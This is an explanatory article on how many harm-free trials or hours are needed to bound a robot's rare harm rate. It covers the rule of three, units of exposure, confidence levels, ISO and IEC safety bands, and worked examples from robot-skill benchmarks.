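# How many failure-free trials are needed to bound a robot's rare harm rate

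## What a test without harm can show

Failure-free testing is a way to support the claim that a machine rarely causes harm. A tester runs the machine a planned number of times and records whether anyone got hurt. If nobody did, the tester concludes that harm is rarer than some stated rate, which can be lower if the test is longer.

Suppose a household robot completes 300 tasks without hurting anyone. A robot that causes harm once in 100 tasks, on average, has a 0.99 probability of completing each task safely, so its probability of completing all 300 safely is 0.99 to the power 300, or 0.049. About one such robot in twenty would therefore pass the test. A robot that causes harm once in 50 tasks would pass only about twice in a thousand tests, so 300 clean tasks are strong evidence against a rate that high. They are almost no evidence against a rate of once in 1,000, because a robot with that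 rate would pass 74% of the time. At 20 tasks a day, such a robot would still hurt someone about every seven weeks on average.

The rarer the harm, the longer the test has to be. The same arithmetic for fatal crashes of self-driving cars gives a test of hundreds of millions of miles.

### Trials, exposure and the harm rate

The household robot is an embodied agent, an AI system that perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body. Robot arms and self-driving cars are other examples. A trial is one test run of such an agent, recorded as harm or no harm.

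*LEASH* (2026), a paper on keeping agent-controlled robots safe, classifies each run as harm, safe success or safe incomplete. Any run that causes harm counts as harm, even if the robot completes its task, as when it serves the soup but scalds the guest. The paper reports the share of safe successes alongside the share of harmful runs because a robot that never moves will never hurt anyone. If a robot mostly stood still during three hundred clean trials, those trials provide little evidence about how safe it is when it works.

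The harm rate is the long-run frequency of a defined harmful event per trial, hour or mile of use. *LEASH* uses the same term for the number of harmful runs divided by the total number of runs. For the household robot, that fraction is 0/300, or zero, but the long-run frequency might be 1 in 500 or 1 in 100,000. When a robotics paper reports a harm rate of 0%, the figure is usually the fraction of harmful runs, though this is worth checking.

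Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, measured in trials, hours or miles. A bound on the harm rate is expressed per unit of that exposure. John D. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, an online explainer, gives the example of a proofreader who reads 200 pages without finding a typo and can put the chance of a typo below about 1.5% per page. Reading 200 clean sentences would also give 1.5%, but per sentence, as Cook explained to a commenter who objected that getting the same figure seemed absurd. Similarly, 300 clean grasps support a claim about the harm rate per grasp, not per cleared table, which may take a robot forty grasps.

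### Scenarios and operating conditions

A scenario is one distinct combination of scene, task, people and events, and a tester may run it several times. Thirty runs of each of ten scenarios make 300 trials, but they may provide much less evidence than 300 different scenarios would. *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots notice and fix their own failures, has 40 tasks with three variants each. It reran variants that a robot had already failed, using fresh agents in two rounds. Both runs ended the same way in 54 of 60 pairs with Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 in control, and in 52 of 72 pairs with Sonnet 5.5. Some of this agreement would arise by chance if most reruns across the variants had the same outcome, and the outcomes were task successes and failures, not injuries. Still, the second run of a scenario probably adds less evidence than the first. *LEAF* treats the agreement as a strength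 because it makes the benchmark reproducible, but it is a drawback when counting trials towards a safety claim.

Robot trials may be correlated even when no scenario is repeated. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that shared setups, operators or continuous operation may cause this, and that an episode of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial.

A robot's harm rate applies only to a particular set of operating conditions, meaning the situations the robot meets in use and how often it meets each one. For example, a robot might cause harm once in 10,000 tasks in an empty kitchen and once in 100 with a toddler underfoot. In a home where a toddler is present for a tenth of the tasks, the overall rate is about 1 in 900. A tester who ran all 300 trials in an empty kitchen would see no harm 97% of the time, and would have learned almost nothing about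 the harm rate in that home. Another of Cook's commenters described the same problem in proofreading. If the early chapters of a book got more editing than the late ones, clean early pages are a poor guide to the rest.

### Two models of rare harm

The calculation for the household robot used the simpler of two standard models. In this model, the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others, and each has the same probability *p* of harm. The chance of *n* trials without harm is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

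The other model suits a robot that runs continuously, such as a delivery robot on a pavement, because its work doesn't divide naturally into separate tries. It assumes that harmful events occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour and that events in one period don't affect those in another. The chance of *t* hours without harm is then e^(−*λt*), where e is about 2.718.

The first model turns into the second if one cuts the time into very short slices and treats each slice as a trial. With *n* slices in *t* hours, each slice has a probability of harm of about *λt*/*n*, and the probability of no harm, (1 − *λt*/*n*)^*n*, approaches e^(−*λt*) as the slices shrink. The two models nearly agree whenever harm in a single trial is unlikely. If the probability of harm is 1 in 100 per task, the chance of completing 300 tasks without harm is 4.9% under the first model and 5.0% under the second. They differ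 more when harm is common. At a probability of 30% per trial, the chance of ten trials without harm is 2.8% under the first model and 5.0% under the second. Detecting harm that common doesn't take a long test. For rare harm, the choice between the models depends mostly on which unit of exposure is easier to count.

If every task lasts half an hour, a rate of one harm per 50 hours corresponds to a probability of almost exactly 1 in 100 per task. This conversion also assumes that every minute is equally dangerous, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil is more dangerous than the same robot folding towels. *Going from the incidence rate (or hazard rate) function to the risk function* (Hanley, 2018) covers the general case, in which the rate varies over time. The integral of the rate over the whole period then replaces *λt*. For example, nine hours of folding towels at 0.001 harms per hour and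 one hour of frying at 0.1 add up to 0.109, which gives about a 10% chance of at least one harm in the ten hours. Nearly all of that risk comes from the frying, so a test that covered only towel folding would miss it, however many hours it ran.

### What "95% confidence" means

A tester who wants to support the claim that a robot causes harm less than once in 100 tasks fixes the length of the test beforehand, at 300 tasks, and passes the robot only if nobody gets hurt. A robot with a true harm rate of exactly 1 in 100 has a 4.9% chance of passing, and any worse robot has a lower chance. So a robot for which the claim is false passes at most 5% of the time. The confidence level, here 95%, is one minus the largest chance that a robot at or above the claimed rate would pass.

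The probability that a robot is safe after passing the test depends partly on the prior confidence, which is the probability given to the safety claim before anyone counts the test results. Many readers take "95% confidence" to mean that the robot is 95% likely to be safe, which may be badly wrong. Suppose that 1,000 robot designs go through the 300-task test, and that 990 of them cause harm once in 100 tasks and the other ten once in 100,000. About 49 of the bad designs pass by luck, along with practically all ten good ones. A buyer who picks one of the designs that passed has about a 17% chance of getting a good one, although each passed a test at 95% confidence. If 900 of the 1,000 had been good, the chance would be above 99%.

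Cook makes the same distinction using two schools of statistics. Confidence levels come from the frequentist school, which treats the harm rate as a fixed unknown number and so does not allow a statement such as "the rate is probably below 1 in 100". The Bayesian school allows that statement, but the statistician must first supply a prior, a distribution that spreads probability over the possible harm rates before seeing the data. With a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the two schools arrive at nearly the same upper bound. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because such a prior assigns a 50% probability to the robot hurting someone in more than half of its tasks, and hardly anyone believes that of a robot about to go on sale.

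### The rule of three

If *n* independent trials produce no harm, the true harm rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This rule of three approximates the zero-failure bound, which is the highest harm rate still compatible, at the chosen confidence, with having seen no harm. For 300 tasks the rule gives 1 in 100, as in the opening example.

The rule comes from medicine. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it widely known in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. The paper dealt with cases such as a surgeon's perfect record so far or a vaccine trial without major side effects.

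Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example in which radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on the first 167 patients given a new agent lists no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. The old agent would also have about a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients, so the report gives no reason to prefer the new one.

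Winkler and his co-authors use the example to argue for priors that reflect what people know. If a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure beforehand that its risk is below 0.75%, then after the 167 patients the doctor can be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%. That is a sixteenth of the rule's figure, from the same patients. Priors meant to express ignorance don't solve the problem, since the ones in common use give answers from almost zero to 1.8%. With so little data, much of any such probability comes from the prior, so anyone who quotes one for a robot should explain where the prior came from.

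The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate of the rate, even when the aim is to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 negative results. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using a best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The bound made the danger to her look smaller because it assumed a higher false-alarm rate.

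Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule and complained that, as keyhole surgery spread, some were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications. Robotics is now in a similar position, and the bound has begun to appear in its literature. Gao and colleagues give it, without the name, as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. (The shortcut 3/*n* gives 15% and 6%. It is slightly too high for small *n*, and medical authors recommend it for samples above 30.) Twenty trials is a realistic number, and *Inspect Robots* (2026), a framework for testing robots controlled by language models, used that many for each instruction. It gave six models four unsafe instructions each and measured how often they refused. A model that refused one of these instructions all 20 times could still, at 95% confidence,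 carry it out up to about one time in seven.

All of this assumes that no harm occurred if none was recorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that reviewers who find a report of zero events check how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thorough their methods of detecting harm were. The rule of three accounts only for the amount of exposure. If observers notice only half of the injuries the household robot causes, 300 tasks with no recorded harm bound the recorded rate at 1 in 100 but the true rate at 1 in 50.

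## Stating the claim: which harm, per what unit, how rare

A testable claim about a robot's safety specifies a harmful event, a unit of exposure, a rate and a confidence level. "The robot hurt nobody in 300 tasks" is too vague to check, because one observer might count a bruise and another only a trip to hospital. The choice of event alone can change the length of the test by a factor of several hundred.

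### The harmful event

Machine safety engineers distinguish harm from the conditions that lead to it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) sets out the chain used in ISO 12100, the general international standard for safe machine design. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to it, and harm is the injury or damage that may result. If the household robot carries a hot pan, the pan is a hazard, a toddler beside it is in a hazardous situation, and a burn is harm. A tester can count any of these, but a claim about burns needs either a count of burns or an argument that connects burns to whatever the tester counted.

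Contact is the easiest event to record, but most contact is harmless. ISO's draft standard for home and service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), defines contact as zero distance between the robot and an object or person, and "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits. For example, a robot that hands people cups touches them by design. If a manufacturer reports no contact other than allowed contact, a buyer learns little without seeing the list of what is allowed.

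The 2025 edition of the standard ISO 10218 limits the force and pressure of contact between people and industrial robots that work beside them without a fence. Axelent, a maker of machine guards, says contact within these limits may cause pain but not injury. A tester could count contacts above the limits, since a force sensor will catch some that an observer would miss. The count would still leave out harm that doesn't come from force, such as a scald from spilled soup.

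The severity of the harm affects the length of the test most, as injury statistics for human workers illustrate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives rates for private industry in 2025. Employers must generally record an injury if it needs more than first aid or keeps the worker from normal duties. For deaths, Mehta reports an official rate of 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024. The bureau counts 100 full-time workers as 200,000 hours of work a year, so these rates are easy to convert to hours. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to each rate.

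| Event | Cases per 100 full-time workers a year | Cases per million hours | Clean hours needed to show a lower rate, at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded injury | 2.2 | 11 | 270,000 |
| Injury or illness with days off work | 0.8 | 4 | 750,000 |
| Death | 0.0033 | 0.0165 | 180 million |

One robot running day and night would need about 31 years to reach the first of these totals and about 21,000 years to reach the last. Testing only for injuries may not be enough to estimate the death rate. Among workers, deaths are some 670 times rarer than injuries, but that ratio may not hold for robots, since a heavy robot might injure people rarely and kill a larger share of those it injures.

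Severity scales also use different thresholds. Under the machine-control standard ISO 13849, an injury is slight if it is normally reversible, and serious if it is normally irreversible or fatal (IFA, 2017). A deep cut that needs stitches and heals would be slight on that scale, but an employer would have to record it.

The claim should cover all harm at or above the chosen severity threshold. A bound on injuries needing treatment then also applies to deaths, but it is a weak bound on deaths, since one per million hours is about 60 times the death rate of US workers. Property damage is better handled in a separate claim. Robots presumably break plates far more often than they injure people, and if damage counted as harm, one broken plate would end a failure-free run even though nobody was hurt.

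### The unit of exposure

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, match the unit to the way a system can fail. They consider a rate over time suitable for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability per demand suitable for one that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For flight controls they suggest a rate per flight, because a dangerous failure is most likely at take-off and landing, however long the cruise. By the same reasoning, a rate per task suits a household robot whose main danger is handing over hot dishes, and a rate per mile suits a delivery robot that might hit someone anywhere along its route.

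If a robot works at a steady pace, stating its harm rate per task instead of per hour doesn't change how much testing is needed. Suppose the claimed rate is one harm per million hours and the robot does 12 tasks an hour. Dividing by 12 gives 8.3 harms per 100 million tasks, and the rule of three then requires about 36 million harm-free tasks at 95% confidence. Those tasks take 3 million hours, the same as the rule requires for the hourly rate.

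A tester can save time by running the tasks faster than an owner would. With helpers resetting the scene, a laboratory might manage 60 tasks an hour and finish in 600,000 hours. This works only if the danger lies in the tasks themselves, because the faster test leaves out any danger between tasks, such as when the robot rolls down a dark hallway.

A harm rate per hour also needs a definition of which hours count. If a robot is switched on for 16 hours a day but works for only two, its maker can record eight times as much exposure by counting the idle time, which makes the harm rate look one-eighth as high.

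A claim can also use hazardous situations as its unit. If someone comes within reach of a hazard once in every 1,000 tasks, a rate of 8.3 harms per 100 million tasks is the same as one harm per 12,000 hazardous situations. That looks much easier to test, but the conversion is only as accurate as the one-in-1,000 figure. The chipmaker Analog Devices illustrates how much such a figure can matter with a safety function that fails one time in ten. The function lets a hazardous event through once in ten years if it is needed once a year, but about once per shift if it is needed every hour.

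### Parity with people

An obvious target is for the robot to be at least as safe as a person doing the same work. That target can be quite lenient. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could lower the risk.

The table lists 11 recorded injuries per million hours for ordinary work, but the rate varies a lot by industry. Counting illnesses as well, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 4.4 cases per 100 full-time workers in transportation and warehousing (22 per million hours) and 0.3 in finance and insurance (1.5 per million hours). Housework is not among the listed industries. The closest match for a robot that cooks and clears tables may be accommodation and food services, at 13.5 per million hours.

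A more serious problem is that these statistics cover only injuries to workers. They include a cleaner's strained back but not the injury of a guest who trips over the cleaner's bucket, and the claim about the robot concerns people like the guest. A robot that injured members of the household 11 times per million hours could be far more dangerous to them than the cleaner it replaced. Crash statistics for human drivers include harm to other people, so parity is easier to define for self-driving cars.

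The comparison also depends on speed. If the robot takes three times as long as a person to clear a table and both cause injuries at the same rate per hour, the robot causes three times as many injuries per table.

### Functional-safety bands

Engineers already set numerical targets for the parts of a machine that protect people. A safety function reduces the risk from a particular hazard, for example by stopping an arm when someone steps too close. The standards IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 grade safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the limits for each SIL, and Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024) charts those for each PL.

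| Dangerous failures per million hours | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | PL a | – |
| 3 to 10 | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 1 to 3 | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | PL e | SIL 3 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | – | SIL 4 |

Most of these bands span a factor of ten, so a target taken from one should specify which end of the band it uses. An annex to IEC 61508 on software with a record of past use applies the strict end. For SIL 2, it gives 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, whereas the lenient end would need 3 million.

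The previous edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for all safety-related control functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee, the 2025 edition sets a default for each function. A protective stop and a speed limit need PL d, an emergency stop needs PL c, and robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b. A designer can depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. Since September 2026, a manufacturer who follows the standard can presume conformity with the matching safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive.

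ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, excludes service robots and household consumer products, so the household robot would fall under ISO 13482 instead. That standard was first published in 2014, and in mid-2026 ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft. The draft bases the control system's required performance on how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether a person could avoid it. It doesn't set one harm rate for all service robots.

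Sensors may not meet such requirements. Jacobs's *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots* shows a draft of the first edition that required PL e for collision avoidance in large passenger-carrying robots, with a note that the sensing might not achieve it.

### Dangerous failures and injuries

A PL d safety function fails dangerously less than once per million hours. That limit applies to dangerous failures of the safety function, not to injuries caused by the robot, and either can happen without the other.

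Most dangerous failures hurt nobody, as when a force limiter fails while the robot is alone in the kitchen. In a worked answer from The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples*, one failure in ten leads to a death, so a tolerable death rate of 1 in 100,000 per year permits a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per year. If someone is within reach a tenth of the time when the household robot's force limiter fails, and a fifth of those people get hurt, there is one injury for every 50 failures. An injury rate of one per million hours would then permit 50 failures per million hours, which is only PL a. This limit assumes that nothing else about the robot injures anyone.

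RVS, a safety-engineering group in Bielefeld, points out that some hazards involve no failure. The household robot's brakes, force limiter and emergency stop may all be working when it sets a hot pan down at the height of a toddler's hand. Such harm may well be the more common kind for a robot controlled by an AI model, and a performance level does not limit how often it happens. IFA explains that the failure rates in ISO 13849 concern random hardware faults, while the standard deals with software errors through requirements on how engineers develop and check the software.

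Daniels and Tudor doubt that software has a failure rate. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fails on 29 February 2020. They attribute to Ladkin and Littlewood the opposing view that failures can still have a rate, because although a program always fails in the same circumstances, nobody knows when those circumstances will arise. That seems reasonable for a household robot, since children and pets turn up unpredictably. It works less well for conditions that arrive on a schedule, such as a leap day or the first Christmas tree, because even a thousand robots tested for a month in June would encounter neither.

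Cutting the power makes an ordinary machine safe, but a walking humanoid falls over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) put a small humanoid in a work cell with a light curtain across the open side and a safety controller to send the stop command. Engineers can calculate failure rates for the curtain and the controller with established methods. They have no such rate for the robot's own response, which is to stop walking and stay upright, so that response has no performance level (PL). If a seller describes a humanoid installation as PL e, a buyer should ask whether the rating includes the robot.

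### A tolerable total for a fleet

A third way to set the target starts from the number of people hurt each year. If 100,000 robots each work 1,000 hours a year, they work 100 million hours in total. At one harm per million hours, they cause 100 harms a year, so a regulator would see about two a week. A household with one robot would expect one harm in a thousand years at the same rate.

The same calculation can also convert a tolerable number of injuries into a maximum rate. If a regulator would tolerate ten injuries a year from this fleet, the rate has to be below one per 10 million hours. If the fleet then grows to a million robots and the tolerable total stays at ten, the rate has to fall to one per 100 million hours, and the test has to be ten times as long.

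Aviation derived its best-known target similarly. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore limited all such failures together to one per 10 million hours. They divided that limit among an assumed hundred kinds of catastrophic failure, allowing each one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend that figure by noting that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of suffering a given kind of failure even once in 30 years.

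The advantage of this approach is that it counts the people the claim is meant to protect, whereas parity uses a rate for different victims and the functional-safety bands count a different event. Its weakness is that there is no formula for how many injuries are tolerable, so someone has to decide. One injury per million hours is a fairly modest target. It is an eleventh of the US worker injury rate and lies on the boundary between PL c and PL d, and it would still mean 100 people a year needing treatment in the fleet above.

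### The confidence level

A robot whose harm rate is exactly at the claimed limit passes half the time at 50% confidence, one time in 20 at 95% and one time in 100 at 99%. For a limit of one harm per million hours, testing at these confidence levels requires about 0.7, 3 and 4.6 million hours without a harm.

The argument for using 50% confidence is that the longer tests needed for higher confidence reject more good robots. A robot ten times safer than the limit passes 93% of the time at 50% confidence, 74% at 95% and 63% at 99%. A company choosing between two prototypes, with engineers standing by, might sensibly accept the lower level. But accepting 50% shortens the test less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for some period without failure, should give even odds that it will run for as long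 again. Someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore has to watch the system run for a billion hours first.

The main reason to use 95% confidence is convention. The annex to IEC 61508 offers both 95% and 99%, and medicine generally uses 95%, so readers know roughly how to interpret it. Using 99% makes sense where the harm is irreversible, or where many makers run the same test, since more unsafe robots will then pass by luck.

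Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% makes the test about half again as long, while claiming a tenfold lower rate makes it ten times as long, so the choice of rate usually deserves more discussion. But the claim still has to state the confidence level. A maker with 3 million harm-free hours can truthfully report a harm rate below one per million hours at 95% confidence, or below one per 4.3 million hours at 50%. Without the confidence level, the second figure makes the robot look much safer.

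### An example claim

The claim is that the household robot causes an injury needing treatment less than once per million operating hours, at 95% confidence. An injury needing treatment is any injury to anyone in the home that needs more than first aid or is fatal, whether the robot strikes the person or leaves a pan where a child can reach it. Only time spent carrying out tasks counts as operating hours, and the robot averages 12 tasks an hour. The claim applies to ordinary homes, with children, visitors and pets present as often as in buyers' homes. It covers one version of the hardware and software because, as Daniels and Tudor insist, test results for one version don't automatically carry over to the next.

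## Calculating the number of failure-free trials or hours

Showing with 95% confidence that the household robot causes less than one injury per million operating hours requires about 3 million hours without an injury. The test has to be long enough that a robot averaging exactly one injury per million hours would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without an injury.

### From a claimed rate to a test length

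Suppose first that the tester counts trials. A robot that causes harm with probability *p* per trial gets through *n* independent trials without harm with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

which the tester rounds up to a whole number. For a rate of 1 in 100, the two logarithms are −2.9957 and −0.01005. Their ratio is 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials.

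When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. This is the rule of three, solved for the number of trials. It gives slightly more trials than needed, 300 instead of 299 at a rate of 1 in 100, and 3,000,000 instead of 2,995,731 at 1 in a million.

For another confidence level, the tester replaces 0.05 with one minus that level. The 3 then becomes 0.69 at 50% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

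| Claimed harm rate | Clean trials at 50% | Clean trials at 95% | Clean trials at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

At 20 tasks a day, one robot would complete the 2,995 trials in about five months and the 2,995,731 trials in 410 years. The numbers in the table are for independent trials. Correlated trials provide less evidence, so a tester would need more of them.

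These numbers apply to any event a tester can count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies them to tests that try to provoke language models into harmful output. Seven of the eight public test suites it examines have at least 299 items, enough to bound the rate at 1 in 100 if there are no failures. The largest has 2,100 items, and a model that produces harmful output on 1 in 1,000 items on average would have a 12% chance of passing them all.

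For a robot that runs continuously, the chance of *t* hours without harm is e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the harm rate per hour. Setting this to 0.05 gives *t* = 2.996/*λ*. At one harm per million hours, that is 3.0 million hours, or 342 years for one robot running day and night.

The test hours can be split among several robots. NIST's *Duane plots*, from the reliability chapter of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, counts ten machines running for 100 hours each as one machine running for 1,000. A thousand household robots running continuously would finish the 3 million hours in 125 days.

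Adding up hours like this assumes that every hour carries the same risk. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test planning, notes that a constant failure rate excludes early failures, wear and gradual improvement. If a cable in the robot's gripper tends to fray after 5,000 hours, running a thousand robots for 3,000 hours each probably won't reveal the problem.

Software can have the same problem. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, after 65,535 runs without failure. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about the second hour. A sensible test plan for the household robot would therefore include running at least a few units for as long as an owner would keep one, even if other units supply most of the hours.

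### Why some papers use 3.7 instead of 3

Some papers give an upper bound of about 3.7/*n* after *n* clean trials, also at 95% confidence, because they use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The upper limit is then the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025, which is approximately −ln(0.025)/*n*, or 3.69/*n*.

If no harm occurred, the lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval is zero, which can't be above the true rate, so the upper limit is actually a 97.5% bound. A safety claim is only that the rate is below some value, so the one-sided 95% bound fits it better.

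After 100 clean trials, the one-sided bound is 3.0% and the two-sided bound is 3.6%. Gao and colleagues' survey of robot learning gives a one-sided bound of 13.9% after 20 clean trials; the two-sided bound would be 16.8%. A buyer comparing two robots should check that both makers used the same kind of bound, since the two-sided bound is about 23% higher for the same evidence.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi et al., 2026) uses the one-sided bound in an acceptance test for control software that a buyer can run but not inspect. The buyer picks a tolerable failure rate and accepts the software only if the upper bound is no higher. At 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, acceptance requires 45 failure-free episodes. An episode counts as a failure if the software breaks a safety limit or doesn't finish the task, so a vendor can't improve the score by making the robot give up early. The simulator starts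 each episode from a new random state to keep the episodes independent.

### The hours in IEC 61508

The annex to IEC 61508 on software with a record of past use includes a table of the failure-free hours needed for each safety integrity level (SIL). As Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, the requirement at 95% confidence ranges from 3 million hours for SIL 1 to 3 billion for SIL 4. For software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency stop, it ranges from 300 failure-free demands to 300,000.

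These figures come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each band. SIL 3 software that acts on demand must fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and the strict end of its band is once in 10,000. The annex's figure is therefore 30,000 failure-free demands, compared with 29,956 in the table above. Its figures for 99% confidence use 4.6 instead of 3. One of them, 460,000 hours for SIL 1, is evidently a misprint for 4.6 million, because a higher confidence level can't need fewer hours than a lower one.

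The household robot's 3 million hours match the annex's figure for SIL 1, although the annex's figure applies to software failures and the robot's to injuries. The annex is guidance, not a requirement of the standard. By contrast, aviation's software standard, DO-178C, doesn't let engineers treat software as having a failure rate in the way hardware does.

### Allowing for harm during the test

A robot fails a zero-harm test at its first harm, even if it is much safer than the claim requires. Suppose the household robot's true injury rate is one per 2 million hours, half the claimed limit. It would average 1.5 injuries in a 3-million-hour test, so its chance of passing is e^(−1.5), or 22%. To have an 80% chance of passing, the robot has to be about 13 times as safe as its maker claims.

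A tester can give robots safer than the limit a better chance of passing by allowing some harms and running the test for longer. If a robot at the limit would average *m* harms during the test, its chance of causing at most one is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*). This falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74, so a test that allows one harm has to last 4.74 million hours instead of 3.0 million. NIST tabulates these values of *m*, which rise to 6.30 for two harms and 7.75 for three. The right-hand columns of the table below give the chance of passing for robots safer than the limit.

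| Harms allowed | Million hours needed | Twice as safe | Five times as safe | Ten times as safe | Times as safe for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 22% | 55% | 74% | 13.4 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 31% | 75% | 92% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 39% | 87% | 97% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 46% | 93% | 99% | 3.4 |

In every row, a robot whose harm rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. Allowing more harms requires more test hours, but it makes a safer robot less likely to fail by chance. Going from zero allowed harms to one reduces that risk the most.

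NIST advises testers to keep raising the number of allowed failures until the test becomes too long. In its example, a factory has about 1,300 hours to decide with 80% confidence whether a new tool averages 400 hours between failures. Allowing one failure takes about 1,200 hours, and allowing two would take about 1,700, so the factory allows one.

Factory tools can break during a test without much consequence, but using a plan that allows one harm by a household robot means accepting that somebody may get hurt. That may be defensible for bruises, and in simulation nobody gets hurt, but it is hard to imagine anyone agreeing to physical trials that allow a death.

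Allowing harms in a test is also difficult in practice, because after a real injury the maker will want to fix the cause, and the fixed robot is a new version that needs its own test. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without a failure to one that had ten failures in 10,000 hours, each repaired. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to keep failing in new ways. Allowing harms therefore helps most when the test runs in simulation, or when the harm is so minor that the maker would leave the robot as it is.

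### A 100-episode exam for robot skills

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a short zero-harm test works in practice. Coding agents wrote programs that each made a simulated two-armed robot do one tabletop job, such as stacking bowls or hanging up a mug. An agent revised its program until the program did well on practice layouts, the time or money ran out, or progress stalled. The researchers then froze the program, which they call a skill, and drew 100 new layouts to test it on.

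To pass, a skill had to succeed on at least 95 layouts and have no safety aborts. It also had to be reasonably fast and no worse than earlier versions, but no skill failed for either of those reasons. The simulator aborted an episode if, for example, an object fell below the table or left the workspace. Those two events caused all 75 aborts in the exams of the first 25 campaigns, each of which was a full attempt to produce a skill for one task. The calculation for aborts is the same as for injuries or any other rare event.

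A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without an abort. At 2% the chance is 13%, and at 3% it is 5%. Completing 100 episodes without an abort therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that a skill aborts in less than 3% of episodes, but it does little to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 wrote the skills in 20 campaigns over seven tasks. Twelve of the skills succeeded on at least 95 layouts, but only seven passed the exam. The other five failed only because they had one to four aborts each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the skills in five more campaigns, and none passed.

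Bai and colleagues then ran four of the five failed skills on 300 more layouts each, to see whether they had been unlucky.

| Skill | Aborts in the exam (100 layouts) | Aborts in the re-run (300 layouts) |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a phone on a stand | 1 | 0 |
| Hanging a mug | 1 | 3 |
| Stacking two bowls, third campaign | 4 | 8 |
| Stacking two bowls, second campaign | 2 | 11 |

The phone skill probably failed by bad luck. Failing the two bowl skills was correct, because their abort rates are about 3% and 4%. The mug skill's abort rate is near 1%, and at that rate, passing or failing the exam is mostly chance.

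Luck may also have helped a skill to pass. The skill from the first campaign for stacking two bowls had no aborts in its exam. When the researchers later ran it on 50 new layouts, it aborted once on its own and twice when a cheap language model was giving it instructions. One abort in 50 is weak evidence that the true rate is 2%, but a skill with that rate would have had a 13% chance of completing the exam without an abort.

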